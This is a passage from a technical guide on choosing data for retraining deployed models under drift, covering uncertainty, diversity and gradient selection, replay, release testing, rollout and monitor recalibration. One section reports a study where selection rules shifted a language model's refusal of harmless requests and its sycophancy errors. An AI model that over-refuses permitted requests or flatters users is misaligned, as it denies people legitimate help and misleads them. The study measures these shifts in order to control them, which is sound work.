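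The unbiased form has a new use in reinforcement learning, where a language model tries questions and learns from rewards. *Why GRPO Needs Normalization* (2026) analyses a version that draws each question in proportion to the standard deviation of its rewards, then rescales the gradient. Suppose a correct answer earns 1 and a wrong one earns 0. A question the model gets right half the time has a standard deviation of 0.5, and one it gets right 99% of the time has a standard deviation of about 0.1, so the algorithm would draw the first question about five times as often.

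*Cost-Aware Learning* (2026) uses a sampling rule that balances the size of each example's gradient against the compute needed to process it, which varies widely because some answers are much longer than others. The standard rule in survey sampling divides the sampling rate by the square root of the cost. Under that rule, if two texts had equal gradients and one took four times as much compute, the algorithm would draw it half as often as the other.

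## Choosing new examples by uncertainty, diversity and gradients

A bank that retrains its classifier rarely trains on every new payment, because it can pay to label only some of them and a large model would take too long to train on all the labelled ones. When choosing which payments to label, the bank has only their inputs and the classifier's predictions to go on. Once payments are labelled, it can also use the classifier's mistakes to choose which ones to train on.

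The value of these savings depends on the business. In the earlier example, each retraining cost $200 for labels and $20 for computing. Halving the number of labels would save $100, while dropping 80% of the training data would save at most $16. A music service, by contrast, gets a free label for a model that predicts the next song every time a user plays one, so only computing is scarce.

### How the rules score an example

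Uncertainty rules favour inputs for which the model gives no clear answer. With the model's probabilities sorted from highest (p_1) to lowest, the common scores are:

- least confidence: 1 − p_1
- margin: p_1 − p_2, where a small value means high uncertainty
- entropy: −Σ p_i · ln p_i
- Gini: 1 − Σ p_i²

For a fraud classifier, which has only two possible answers, all four rules rank payments in the same order, with those closest to 50% at the top. With more possible answers, their rankings can differ. Suppose a model gives three labels probabilities of 50%, 49% and 1% for one photograph and 40%, 30% and 30% for another. The margin rule ranks the first photograph higher, while the other three rank the second higher.

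Uncertainty rules can waste labels on near-copies. If 100 almost identical payments all score 50%, the rule may pick all of them. The rule also skips payments that the classifier confidently gets wrong, such as small supermarket purchases once thieves have started making them.

Diversity rules are meant to cover the range of inputs. One rule, geometric diversity, describes each input by features from a pre-trained network and calculates the determinant of the matrix of similarities between the chosen inputs. For two inputs with similarity s, the determinant is 1 − s². Two near-copies with s = 0.99 score 0.02, while two unrelated inputs with s = 0.1 score 0.99. Other rules group the inputs into clusters and take some from each, or choose inputs that together activate as many of the network's internal units as possible. None of these rules checks whether the model already handles the chosen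 inputs well.

Gradient rules favour examples that would change the model's parameters in the same direction as recent data would. If g(x) is the gradient of the loss on example x, a typical score is the average similarity to the gradients of m recent examples x′:

score(x) = (1/m) · Σ cos(g(x), g(x′))

The cosine is 1 for gradients that point the same way and −1 for gradients that point in opposite directions. A gradient depends on the label, so the rule works only on labelled data. For the last layer of a fraud classifier, the gradient is (p − y) · h(x), where p is the predicted probability of fraud, y is 1 for fraud and 0 for a legitimate payment, and h(x) is the features passed to the last layer.

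Gradient scores can respond to concept drift, but density-ratio weights cannot. Suppose the classifier gives small supermarket purchases a 2% chance of fraud. An old legitimate purchase has the gradient 0.02 · h(x), and a recent fraudulent one with the same features has the gradient −0.98 · h(x). The cosine similarity of the two gradients is −1, which lowers the old example's score.

However, cosines don't depend on the lengths of the gradients. If 20% of recent purchases of this kind are fraudulent, the old honest purchase still has an average cosine of 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6 with them, so the rule would probably keep it. The average of the recent gradients is (0.8 × 0.02 − 0.2 × 0.98) · h(x) = −0.18 · h(x), which points the opposite way from the old purchase's gradient, so a rule that compared old purchases with this average would reject the outdated ones.

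### Comparing rules on small label budgets

*Empirical Insights of Test Selection Metrics under Multiple Testing Objectives* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared 14 selection rules with random choice. The rules picked 50 to 200 inputs for labelling from sets of handwritten digits, film reviews, Android apps and images for steering a car. In 17 of the 30 settings, half of the inputs came from shifted data.

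Retraining on randomly chosen inputs raised accuracy by an average of 4.0 percentage points. Nine other selection rules could be used in all 30 settings. Five of these did better than random choice, but the best raised accuracy by only 4.5 points. Another five rules apply only to classification. Two of them, entropy and Gini, raised accuracy by 3.7 and 3.6 points on those tasks, and random choice beat both in most settings.

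The gain from retraining depended much more on the data than on the rule for choosing examples. When the inputs resembled the original training data, retraining usually raised accuracy only a little and sometimes lowered it. On digits that had been altered to fool the model, even retraining on randomly chosen examples raised accuracy by 38 points.

A rule's success at finding a model's mistakes was a poor guide to whether retraining on its choices would help. One rule compares an input's distance from training examples of its predicted class with its distance from examples of other classes. It was the best at finding mistakes, and on average the model had misclassified 105 of the 125 inputs it chose, but retraining on them lowered accuracy by an average of 0.3 points. With Android apps from 2019, the model had misclassified every app the rule chose, and accuracy fell by 28 points after retraining.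 In that test, the researchers retrained the model on the chosen apps alone, so the retraining data included no apps it had previously classified correctly.

They also compared training on the chosen inputs alone with adding them to the old training data. For steering, the chosen inputs alone gained 1.7 points and the combined data gained 3.7, but the combined data's advantage came entirely from one setting, in which images were altered to fool the model. Across the other seven steering settings, the chosen images alone gained 0.8 points and the combined data gained 0.3. For Android apps, the chosen inputs alone gained 1.1 points and the combined data gained 0.1. The old data can dilute the effect of a few hundred new examples, but leaving it out is risky if the selection rule is badly biased.

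The ranking of the rules also changed with the number of labels. A rule that maximises the spread of the inputs' features ranked last with 50 labels and first with 200. However, in a further test on film reviews with 500 to 1,000 labels, it gained only 1.4 points, compared with 4.5 for random choice and 4.9 for geometric diversity.

Selection times also varied widely. To choose 200 inputs in every setting of a data set, random selection took an average of 0.06 seconds, one clustering rule took 39 seconds and a detailed version of neuron coverage took over an hour. The clustering rule's average gain was slightly higher than that of the neuron coverage method.

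### PROM: labelling inputs that fit the old data badly

Another way to choose inputs before they have labels is to look for predictions that are unusual given the model's past behaviour. *Enhancing Deployment-Time Predictive Model Robustness for Code Analysis and Optimization* (Wang, Lenihan and Wang, 2025) presents PROM, a tool that does this. PROM holds out 10% of the training data, up to 1,000 examples, for comparison. For each new input, it normally takes the nearest half of these examples and calculates two scores.

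- **Credibility:** Among the comparison examples whose label matches the model's prediction, this is the share that fit the model at least as badly as the new input. If 3 out of 100 honest payments fit as badly as a new payment that the classifier calls honest, the credibility is 0.03.
- **Confidence:** This depends on k, the number of labels that remain plausible for the input. With the default settings it is e^(−(k−1)²/18), so it is highest when exactly one label is plausible.

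PROM flags an input if both scores are below a threshold. It does this with four measures of fit and takes a majority vote.

PROM's default settings would not work for a fraud classifier. With two possible labels, k can only be 0, 1 or 2, so the confidence score is never below 0.946. The default threshold is 0.9, so PROM would never flag a payment. A bank would have to use its automatic search for better settings.

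The researchers tested PROM with 13 models on five tasks, which involved finding bugs in programs or making programs run faster. PROM flagged 96% of the models' mistakes on average, along with 14% of their correct predictions. The researchers then labelled at most 5% of the flagged inputs and retrained the models. In one task, models trained on code from 2013 to 2020 had to identify security bugs in code from 2021 to 2023. Retraining raised their accuracy from 13.5% to 72.5%. In another task, the models chose whether a program should run on a CPU or a GPU, and retraining raised the performance they achieved from 63% to 79% of the best possible.

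These results show that a few new labels can repair a badly outdated model, but not that PROM chose the best examples to label. The researchers compared the updated models only with the old ones, not with models updated on the same number of randomly chosen examples. On the security bugs, about 86% of predictions were wrong, so a random sample would also have consisted mostly of mistakes. On the CPU and GPU task, PROM found every mistake, but only 58% of its decisions to accept or reject a prediction were correct.

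Labelling fewer examples matters in this field because finding the correct label can mean running a program under many settings. Retraining took less than an hour.

### Ten years of listening at Spotify

When labels are already available, selection can use gradients. A Spotify study, *Efficient Dataset Selection for Continual Adaptation of Generative Recommenders* (2026), used music and podcast histories from about 10,000 users between 2015 and 2025 to train a model that predicted the next item each user would play. The researchers trained it on data up to the start of 2022, then updated it every six months and tested each version on the following six months.

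The accuracy measure was NDCG@50, which gives more credit the higher the item actually played ranks among the model's 50 best guesses. Without retraining, this score fell by 12% after one year and 31% after three. The table shows how much of the gap between no retraining and retraining on all new data each method closed. Each selection method used 20% of the new data.

| New data used | Gap closed after one year | Gap closed after three years |
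|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 0% |
| Random 20% | 38% | 42% |
| 20% chosen by the model's internal representations | 55% | 61% |
| 20% chosen by gradients, with diversity | 72% | 78% |
| All | 100% | 100% |

The researchers scored the new data against a reference set of 100 random histories from the most recent month. The gradient method computed the cosine score above using gradients from the model's final attention layer. The representation method compared the network's internal representations of the histories, which requires no gradients. Increasing the reference set to 1,000 histories did not meaningfully change the representation method's results. A third method did much worse. Like DSIR, it compares only the items in each history and does not use the model.

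The best method drew histories in batches of 128, and histories with higher scores were more likely to be drawn. After each batch, it lowered the score of every remaining history by its average similarity to that batch. For example, a history with a score of 0.6 and an average similarity of 0.5 would drop to 0.1, while one with a score of 0.4 and an average similarity of 0.1 would drop only to 0.3. The second history would then be more likely to be drawn.

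This sampling procedure accounts for part of the lead over the representation method, which in the table took the highest-scoring and lowest-scoring histories without correcting for similarity. Taking only the highest-scoring histories gave even worse results, probably because it left out rarer listening habits. In separate comparisons, gradients worked better than representations, and adding diversity improved results further.

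Using 20% of the new data reduced computing by less than 80% because, at each update, the researchers added the chosen histories to all the old training data and trained for another 50 passes. The old data covered seven years, or 14 half-years. If every half-year had produced the same amount of data, the first update would have used 14.2 half-years of data instead of 15, which would have reduced computing by about 5%. An operator could reduce it further by training only on the new selection or on a sample of the old data, but the recovery rates in the table might not hold.

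In another test, the best rule depended on how long the model had to work without an update. The researchers trained models on part of the data from before 2022 and compared them with a model trained on all of it. With 20% of the data, the representation method reached 89% of the full model's score over the next week, and random choice reached 85%. Over the next year, random choice did better, with 96% against 93%. With only 10% of the data, the gap over the year was wider, with random choice at 93% and the representation method at 86%. Favouring particular listening habits seems to help for a short time, while broad coverage matters more if the operator updates the model rarely. The test did not include gradient scores.

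### The cost of scoring

Scoring also takes computing. Let one unit be the cost of a training pass over all the new data. If scoring costs s units and the operator trains on a share k of the data for E passes, the total is

s + k · E

Calculating the gradient for every example takes about as much compute as one training pass over all the data, so s = 1. Selecting 20% of the data and training on it for 50 passes takes 1 + 0.2 × 50 = 11 units, compared with 50 for training on everything. With a single pass, selecting and training take 1.2 units, compared with 1 for training on everything, so selection increases the total compute even if it picks the best examples.

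Random sampling is a more demanding comparison because it requires no scoring. The operator could use the computation that gradient scores need to train on more random examples instead. The table is based on the assumption that scoring by representations needs only a forward pass of the network, which takes about a third as much computation as a training pass.

| Passes | All new data | 20% by representations | 20% by gradients | Random share affordable at the cost of gradients |
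|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.53 | 1.2 | 100% |
| 3 | 3 | 0.93 | 1.6 | 53% |
| 5 | 5 | 1.33 | 2 | 40% |
| 50 | 50 | 10.33 | 11 | 22% |

Scoring examples by gradient adds little compute when training takes 50 passes, and the selected subset has to outperform only a random 22% of the data trained with the same total compute. Fine-tuning a language model typically takes about three passes, so scoring uses a much larger share of the compute, and the subset has to outperform a random sample more than two and a half times its size.

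The last-layer gradient (p − y) · h(x) takes less compute than a full gradient because it needs only the prediction, the label and the features, all of which are available after a forward pass. The Spotify researchers estimated that gradient scores take three times as much compute as representation scores. That estimate is probably too high for their own method, because calculating gradients for the final attention layer does not require backpropagating through the earlier layers.

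### Frequency times volume

Böther, Robroek and colleagues (2025) describe *Modyn*, an open-source system that manages repeated retraining. They treat the cost of training as proportional to how often the operator retrains and how many examples it uses each time. A bank that retrains every month on 100,000 payments processes 1.2 million a year if each run goes through its data once. Retraining every quarter on 50,000 would reduce this to 200,000, one sixth as many.

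Retraining less often does not always reduce the total number of examples used for training. If the bank trains only on payments that have arrived since the last update, monthly updates use 100,000 payments each and quarterly ones use 300,000, so both schedules use 1.2 million a year. Fewer updates then save only the work done for each release, such as validation.

The researchers compared nine selection rules that each kept half of the labelled data for training. On school portraits from 1930 to 2013, training on all the data gave an average accuracy of 92.3%. Selecting by entropy gave 91.4%, and selecting by least confidence or by margin gave 91.2%. Drawing a new random half for each pass gave 88.8%. Sampling by loss or by gradient size did worse than keeping one fixed random half.

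A model trained on all the data from a set of photographs of 6,404 landmarks had the right landmark among its top five guesses 51.5% of the time. With half the data, the best rule, margin, gave 44%, but drawing new random halves gave 43%, ahead of entropy and least confidence. With a quarter, random choice (33.6%) did better than margin (32.6%) and about matched sampling by gradient size (33.7%). With an eighth, even a fixed random sample did as well as any other method.

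The uncertainty rules also save less than half of the computing when they choose half of the examples, because the system must first run the network forwards on every example. If that takes a third of the computing of a full training pass, training on the chosen half brings the total to 1/3 + 1/2 = 5/6 of a pass, a saving of about 17%. Reusing the first forward run could raise the saving to 33%. Choosing half at random saves 50%.

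Böther and colleagues tested retraining frequency on the same portraits, with each update using all data since the last one.

| Trigger | Updates | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Every year | 75 | 93.1% |
| Every three years | 26 | 92.8% |
| Drift score, automatic threshold | 14 | 92.7% |
| Drift score, fixed threshold, 1-day window | 8 | 90.1% |
| Drift score, fixed threshold, 5-day window | 3 | 88% |

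The drift scores were MMD values, calculated on the model's internal description of each portrait. The automatic version retrained when a score was in the top 5% of the previous 15. It needed no threshold chosen for the data, which suits operators who have no history to tune on. Its advantage over a simple schedule was small, since retraining every five years, or about 15 times, gave 92.4%.

On the titles of scientific papers, the automatic trigger retrained the model 30 times, and the model's top two guesses included the correct subject 73.8% of the time. Triggers based on accuracy were very sensitive to their threshold. A threshold of 70% caused 12 updates, while 75% caused 154.

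### Quilt: choosing whole periods

A bank with several years of labelled payments could also choose which periods to retrain on. Last winter's payments, for example, may be useful again while those from a spring fraud wave are misleading. *Quilt* (Kim, Hwang and Whang, 2023) uses a drift detector to split the history into periods. The operator then labels some current data and uses part of it for training and part for checking which old periods help.

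Write ḡ_old for the average gradient of an old period and ḡ_now for that of the current checking data. Quilt calculates two scores:

gain = ḡ_old · ḡ_now

disparity = ‖ḡ_old − ḡ_now‖

The gain is positive if a small training step on the old period would also reduce the loss on current data. The disparity is the distance between the gradients for the old period and the current data, and it grows if the same inputs now have different labels. Quilt keeps a period if its gain is positive and its disparity is below a threshold, and it repeats this selection before every training pass.

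Suppose the current gradient is (2, 1) and the disparity threshold is 1.

| Period | Average gradient | Gain | Disparity | Keep? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Winter | (2, 0.5) | 4.5 | 0.5 | Yes |
| Spring | (−1, 1) | −1 | 3 | No |
| Summer | (1, 2) | 4 | 1.41 | No |

The summer data would reduce the current loss at first, but their disparity suggests that the relation between inputs and labels has changed.

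Kim and colleagues compared Quilt with training on all periods and with training on the current one alone.

| Data | All periods | Current period only | Quilt | Share of old periods Quilt used |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SEA (artificial) | 84.9% | 86.4% | 88.8% | 31% |
| Random RBF (artificial) | 82.1% | 67.9% | 83.3% | 39% |
| Sine (artificial) | 44.9% | 89.9% | 93.6% | 21% |
| Electricity prices | 69.4% | 70.9% | 72.8% | 28% |
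| Weather | 80.0% | 75.6% | 79.6% | 31% |
| Spam | 97.0% | 95.5% | 97.4% | 40% |

On the two-class Sine data, where concept drift was severe, old labels made a model trained on all periods less accurate than guessing. On the weather and spam data, where old examples remained useful, Quilt was about as accurate as a model trained on all periods.

The disparity score accounts for most of the accuracy gain under severe drift. Accuracy on Sine fell to 89.0% when the disparity score was removed, compared with 94.1% when the gain score was removed, though removing the gain score made training take longer. Quilt took less time than training on all periods for four of the six data sets, but more time for Sine and spam, because it rescores every period before each pass.

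Quilt needs a small number of recent labels, between 60 and 430 after each drift in these tests. A bank would have to pay investigators to label payments instead of waiting for customers to dispute them. Selecting whole periods can also discard too much data, because a fraud wave in one channel makes the whole period look outdated even if payments in other channels are still useful.

### The case for random choice

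Random selection takes almost no computation, has no settings to tune and does not depend on the model's uncertainty estimates. It selects examples the model gets confidently wrong in proportion to how often they occur. It also keeps common inputs in the training data, which helps protect the model's existing accuracy on them.

A random sample can also be used to evaluate the current model before retraining. In the comparison by Zhang and colleagues, accuracy measured on randomly chosen inputs was off by about 2 percentage points on classification tasks, while accuracy measured on inputs chosen by entropy was off by 36 points, an extreme case of the bias described earlier.

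The amount of recent data an operator collects can matter more than how it selects from that data. Wang, Ge and Yamagishi (2025), in *Towards Data Drift Monitoring for Speech Deepfake Detection*, updated a detector of computer-generated speech with randomly chosen recordings. They considered that random choice took little effort and was only slightly worse than active learning. On the newest speech generators, the detector's equal error rate (the error rate at the threshold where it misses the same share of fakes as it falsely flags of real recordings) was 6.4% before the update. Half an hour of fake speech from those generators, with as much real speech, hardly changed it, but eight hours reduced it to 0.6%. Eight hours from older generators reduced it only to 4.0%. Some of the benefit of more data may come from more training steps, since every update made five passes over its data.

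The strongest evidence against random choice comes from Spotify, where choosing examples by gradients and diversity closed nearly twice as much of the gap as choosing them at random. On the school portraits, choosing by entropy also beat drawing new random halves, by 2.6 points. Both tests used labelled data, so they are better evidence that selection saves computing than that it saves labels.

Rare outcomes are the main problem for a bank. If one payment in a thousand is fraudulent, 200 random payments will usually contain no fraud, and disputes are slow to reveal a new tactic. The bank could therefore choose half the payments it labels by uncertainty and half at random, with a diversity rule to avoid near-copies among the uncertain ones.

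The bank can test such a plan on its own past payments. It would take a quarter whose disputes have closed, hide the labels and use each rule, including random choice, to pick 200 payments. It would then retrain one model on each selection and compare the models on the next quarter. Repeating this over several quarters would show whether a rule's advantage is larger than the variation between random samples.

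## Updating the model and checking it before release

Once the bank has chosen which payments to train on, it can fine-tune the current classifier on them or train a new one from scratch on old and new payments together. Fine-tuning takes less computing because it reuses earlier training, but the model may lose some of what it learned from older data. Either way, the new version can differ from the old one in ways that the overall error rate does not show, so the bank has to test it before using it to block payments.

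### Fine-tuning or starting again

Garg, Farajtabar and colleagues (2023), in *TiC-CLIP*, made an early large-scale comparison using CLIP, a type of model that matches pictures with captions. They sorted captioned web pictures by date and trained on them in seven yearly batches, ending in 2022.

Training from scratch on all the data so far took one unit of computing for the first batch, two for the second and so on, for a total of 28 over seven batches. Continuing from the previous version took one unit per batch, or seven in total. In both cases the final model had received seven units of training. Continuing used a quarter of the computing because it did not repeat earlier training. With T batches, training from scratch would take (T + 1)/2 times as much computing as continuing.

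The table shows the final model's accuracy on ImageNet, and how often the models matched pictures and captions correctly, averaged over all versions.

| Method | Relative computing | ImageNet | Pictures from earlier years | Pictures from the current year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Continue on new data only | 1 | 44.7% | 52.6% | 58.4% |
| Continue on new data and as much old data | 1 | 47.7% | 60.9% | 58.2% |
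| Continue on new data and all old data | 1 | 48.9% | 62.1% | 57.3% |
| The same, with longer training | 1.5 | 53.0% | 63.0% | 57.8% |
| Train from scratch each year | 4 | 53.6% | 64.3% | 58.6% |

With longer training, the continued model came within 0.6 points of the ImageNet accuracy of the model trained from scratch, using 2.7 times less compute. Training from scratch with only the compute of a single update did far worse than continuing. On a smaller set of Flickr pictures, training from scratch this way reached 5.2% accuracy on ImageNet, compared with 29.3% for continuing.

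Li, Armandpour and colleagues (2025) ran a longer test in *TiC-LM*, using language models with three billion parameters and 114 snapshots of the web from May 2013 to July 2024. They trained one model on 110 billion tokens (words or parts of words) from the first snapshot, then updated it on about 2.9 billion more from each later one, 440 billion in all. For comparison, they trained seven models from scratch, one about every two years, on a total of 1,160 billion tokens. The updated model nearly matched the from-scratch series on older text and beat it on current text, with 2.6 times less computing.

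By the end, the continued model had seen twice as many tokens as the last of the seven models. When Li and colleagues halved its training to remove this advantage, it did slightly worse. Continuing is cheaper for an operator who needs many versions over the years, but for a single version, training from scratch on the same number of tokens gives a slightly better model.

For a small fraud classifier, the saving hardly matters, because computing was only $20 of the $500 retraining cost in the earlier example.

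### Forgetting and replay

A model can forget because the same parameters handle every kind of input. Write g_new for the average gradient on new payments and g_old for the average gradient on old ones. A training step of size η on the new payments changes the loss on old payments by about

−η · (g_old · g_new)

If the dot product of the two gradients is negative, a step on new payments raises the loss on old payments. For example, if g_new = (2, −2), g_old = (1, 2) and η = 0.01, the step lowers the loss on new payments by 0.08 but raises the loss on old payments by 0.02.

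Replay mixes old examples into the training data. If half the examples are old, the training step uses the average gradient, (1.5, 0). The loss then falls by 0.015 on old payments and by 0.03 on new ones. Replay prevents the forgetting, but the model learns the new payments less than half as fast as it would without replay.

Li and colleagues found the same trade-off. They measured perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts text better. The table shows how far each method's perplexity was above or below that of a model trained from scratch on all 114 snapshots.

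| Training text at each update | Total tokens (billions) | Older snapshots | Current snapshot | Later snapshots |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New only | 440 | +8.5% | −1.1% | +15.6% |
| Half new, half old | 440 | +0.7% | +0.7% | +16.3% |
| Equal amounts from every snapshot so far | 440 | +0.1% | +4.5% | +17.8% |
| Half new, half old, with smaller steps over time | 440 | −0.2% | +1.6% | +16.6% |
| From scratch every two years | 1,160 | −0.3% | +3.8% | +17.7% |

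Training on equal amounts of text from every snapshot worked badly because the share of new text shrank with each update. By the last update, less than 1% of the training text was new. Fixing the share of new text at half avoided this and still prevented nearly all the forgetting.

Li and colleagues also tried elastic weight consolidation, which slows changes to the parameters that mattered most for older data and needs no old examples during an update. Perplexity on older snapshots was still 5.7% too high, and the method used more memory and time than replay.

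Replay can hurt when old data is misleading. On documentation for PyTorch, a programming library released in 2016, training on new text alone gave a perplexity 0.2% below the comparison model's. Perplexity was 3.3% above the comparison model's when half the training text was old, and 12.6% above when every snapshot contributed equally. Replay helped on mathematics questions, which change slowly. It could cause the same problem for a bank facing concept drift as it did for PyTorch, because replaying last year's small supermarket purchases would train the classifier again to treat them as safe.

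How much computing replay needs depends on what the operator holds fixed. Li and colleagues kept the number of tokens per update constant, so replay needed no extra computing but halved the amount of new text. A bank that trains on all its new payments and adds an equal number of old ones doubles its computing. It also has to store the old payments, which privacy rules may forbid. The 2.6-fold saving leaves out storage costs, which Li and colleagues assumed would be much smaller than training costs. The bank may not need to keep all its old payments, though. In the CLIP tests, limiting the old data to the size of the new batch cut the data in the last update by a factor of 3.5, and Garg and colleagues report results within 2% of those with all the old data.

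The size of the training steps matters too. For the monthly language-model updates, the best maximum step size was one-thirtieth of the maximum used in the initial training. For the yearly CLIP updates, the original maximum worked best. Operators have to tune this setting for their own update schedule. They should use only early updates to do so, as Li and colleagues did, because later data would not have been available at the time.

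### Same task score, different behaviour

The choice of training data affects more than the task the operator wants to improve. Zeng, Yang and Yang (2026), in *Online Data Selection Is Implicit Alignment*, fine-tuned an eight-billion-parameter language model on a tenth of a pool of 300,000 instructions and answers. They varied only the selection rule, which scored the examples during training.

| Selection rule | Task score | Refuses harmful requests | Refuses harmless requests | Average answer (tokens) | Sycophancy errors |
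|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 67.9 | 81.2% | 9.6% | 184 | 24.7 |
| High loss | 70.8 | 76.9% | 11.3% | 202 | 28.5 |
| High quality score | 71.6 | 85.1% | 14.4% | 207 | 26.8 |
| Diversity | 69.4 | 82.3% | 10.4% | 189 | 25.4 |
| Quality score with balanced behaviour | 71.4 | 81.9% | 10.5% | 190 | 25.2 |

The models produced by the loss and quality rules differed by only 0.8 points in task score, but by 8.2 points in how often they refused harmful requests. An operator who compared only task scores would have missed the difference in refusals.

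The selected data explains some of the changes. Long answers were 68% more common in the quality rule's selection than in the pool, and refusals were 47% more common. The resulting model wrote longer answers and refused more often. But refusals were also 25% more common in the high-loss selection, and the model trained on it refused fewer harmful requests than the one trained on random data. This contradicts Zeng and colleagues' claim that the selected data predicts the direction of the shift.

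The last rule in the table adds a penalty when the selected answers differ from the pool in features such as length, refusals and agreement with the user. It kept 3.5 of the 3.7 points that the quality rule gained over random selection, while most behaviour stayed close to the random baseline. Balancing topics alone did much less to stop answers from getting longer.

These figures are measurements, but other parts of the study are plans, predictions or statements without numbers. Zeng and colleagues say that full fine-tuning confirmed the main trends they found with LoRA, a method that trains a small set of added parameters. They give no figures for that check, for the comparisons with topic-matched random data, or for the proposed analysis of the model's internals. They set out to measure eight behaviours, but their tables have no results for calibration or for resistance to jailbreaks (prompts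 written to get around a model's safeguards).

Their overall drift index is hard to reconcile with the table. It divides each change by its standard deviation between random-selection runs, then combines the results. With equal weights, the high-loss rule's index of 0.42 could fit the 4.3-point fall in harmful refusals only if random runs typically varied by 10 points or more, in which case the 8.2-point difference could be noise. The index was probably calculated differently, but the refusal rates have no error margins, so the size of the effect remains uncertain.

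### SAFE-DRIFT: a budget for unwanted changes

Jung, Pandia and colleagues (2026), in *SAFE-DRIFT*, try to prevent side effects when they select the data. In their paper, "drift" means a change in the model's behaviour and not in its inputs. The operator supplies a large pool of candidate examples, a small set of target examples that represent the skill to improve, and a reference set of prompts on which the model should keep behaving as before. The method has four steps:

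1. Calculate the average gradient g on the target examples.
2. Measure how strongly each direction of parameter change affects the model's answers to the reference prompts. The result is a matrix F, the Fisher information. For a small parameter change Δ, the change in the answers is about ½ · Δᵀ F Δ.
3. Find the change Δ that improves the target skill most without exceeding a limit on ½ · Δᵀ F Δ or on the length of Δ. When both limits apply, Δ is proportional to −(F + αI)⁻¹ g, where I is the identity matrix and the limits determine α.
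4. Pick examples one at a time so that training on them together would move the parameters as nearly as possible by Δ.

Suppose a model has two parameters. Changing either one improves the target skill equally, but changing the first affects the reference answers 25 times as much as changing the second. Ordinary gradient selection favours moving both by the same amount, while SAFE-DRIFT with α = 5 favours moving the second five times as far as the first. For a step of the same length, SAFE-DRIFT gives 83% of the improvement that ordinary selection does, with 15% of the unwanted change to the reference answers.

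Jung and colleagues compared SAFE-DRIFT with random selection, DSIR, LESS and Prismatic Synthesis, which groups examples by gradient and favours the small groups. They fine-tuned seven-billion-parameter models three times for each method. The table shows changes in percentage points for three of their four settings.

| Measure | Random | DSIR | LESS | Prismatic | SAFE-DRIFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
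| Programming (target) | +13.6 | +12.2 | +11.6 | +11.8 | +13.2 |
| Preference for stereotypes (keep near 0) | +0.5 | +1.2 | +1.0 | +1.0 | +0.1 |
| Medical questions (target) | +3.3 | +3.9 | +2.1 | +2.7 | +1.5 |
| Truthfulness (preserve) | −6.9 | −8.3 | −6.2 | −8.0 | −3.8 |
| Following instructions (target) | +3.5 | −0.4 | +2.2 | +3.3 | +4.1 |
| General knowledge (preserve) | −0.8 | −0.7 | +0.5 | −0.5 | +0.5 |

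SAFE-DRIFT roughly halved the loss of truthfulness in the medical setting, but it also had the smallest medical gain. The differences in stereotype scores are about as large as the variation between repeated runs. In the remaining setting, emotional support, fine-tuning improved the reference skills as well, so there was little loss to prevent.

Jung and colleagues also report that SAFE-DRIFT beat replay, but the replay baselines were weak. Replay should reduce changes in the model's reference answers, but in the programming setting, adding 10% replay to LESS raised the measured change from 0.0098 to 0.0152 and cut the programming gain from about 12 points to 2. The replayed examples were sentences from a test of stereotypes, and training on them may have changed how the model responds to similar sentences. SAFE-DRIFT's measured change was 0.0127, higher than for random selection, DSIR or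 LESS without replay.

A more direct method did better in the medical setting. It adds a penalty during training whenever the model's answers to reference prompts move away from the original model's. With this penalty, Prismatic gained 3.0 points on medical questions and 0.9 on the reference tasks, while SAFE-DRIFT gained 3.4 on medical questions but lost 3.5 on the reference tasks. SAFE-DRIFT's limit applies to a predicted training step, not to the finished model, so the operator still has to test the result.

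### Comparing the old and new versions

The bank should compare the two versions on a random sample of recent payments that neither was trained on. If the new classifier's training data ends in March, the test payments should come from April or later, because a random split of the March data would not show how well the classifier handles new conditions. Holding out the newest month makes the training data a month older. The bank could retrain with April included after the test, but it would then release a version it had not tested.

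Running both versions on the same payments makes the comparison much more precise. Suppose that on 5,000 payments, the old version makes 300 mistakes and the new one 250. The new version corrects 100 of the old mistakes and makes 50 new ones. The error rate has fallen by 1 percentage point, with a standard error of

√(100 + 50) / 5,000 = 0.24 points

If the bank had tested each version on a separate sample of 5,000 payments, the standard error would have been 0.46 points. The bank would have needed about three and a half times as many payments for the same precision.

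The bank can run both versions on the unlabelled sample of 5,000 payments and label only the 150 on which they disagree. Where the versions agree, they are either both right or both wrong, so those payments do not affect the difference between their error rates. A fraud classifier has only two possible answers, so where the versions disagree, exactly one is right. These labels give the change in the error rate, but not the error rate itself.

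An overall improvement can hide harm to a smaller group. If 250 of the payments were made abroad, mistakes on them could rise from 10 (4%) to 25 (10%) while total mistakes fell from 300 to 250. The bank should choose the groups before it sees the results, because testing many groups, like repeated checks, makes a false alarm more likely. A bad result in a small group is a reason to label more payments from that group before releasing the new version.

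### Shadow running, rollout and rollback

A model that passes these tests can still fail in service, for example because a feature arrives late or in a different format. In shadow running, the new version scores live payments alongside the old one, but the bank uses only the old version's scores to decide which payments to block. Without affecting customers, the bank can check the new version's speed, its missing inputs and the share of payments it would flag. Shadow running cannot show how customers or thieves will react to the new decisions.

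The bank can then let the new version decide a small share of payments and increase the share in stages. It should assign cards at random and keep each card with the same version so that customers get consistent treatment. Early stages can reveal serious faults, but small losses of accuracy take longer to find. If the bank handles 100,000 payments a day, a 1% stage covers 1,000. At a fraud rate of one in a thousand, those include about one fraud a day, far too few to measure recall. But if the old version flags 2% of payments, the bank expects 20 flags a day and would notice a jump to 40 on the first day.

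If the new version goes wrong, the bank can roll back to the old one, provided it has kept the old model, its flagging threshold and the code that prepares its inputs. It needs that code because an old model can fail on features that someone has since redefined. The bank should also decide in advance which results will trigger a rollback. Rolling back stops the new version from doing further harm but doesn't undo its earlier decisions to block or approve payments.

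### Recalibrating the monitors

Many of the monitors described earlier depend on the model they track. Average Thresholded Confidence, for example, uses a confidence threshold that the bank set from the old classifier's mistakes. Suppose the new classifier is more confident overall, and only 2% of its predictions fall below the old threshold although 5% are wrong. The monitor would estimate an error rate of 2% from the first day. The bank has to reset the threshold using the new classifier's predictions on labelled payments outside its training data. The same applies to D3M's disagreement limits and to the decision trees that identify a model's weak regions.

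Tests for changed inputs also need new reference data after retraining. If the bank retrains the classifier to handle more app payments but still compares production data with the old payment mix, the alarm will continue even though the classifier has adapted.

Sequential tests of the error rate have to start again too, and each restart brings a new chance of a false alarm.

Restarting creates a further risk if the bank measures each version against its own initial error rate. With a tolerance of 1 percentage point, the error rate could rise by almost a point with every release without setting off an alarm. Using the same error limit for every version prevents this.

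### Models that influence their own labels

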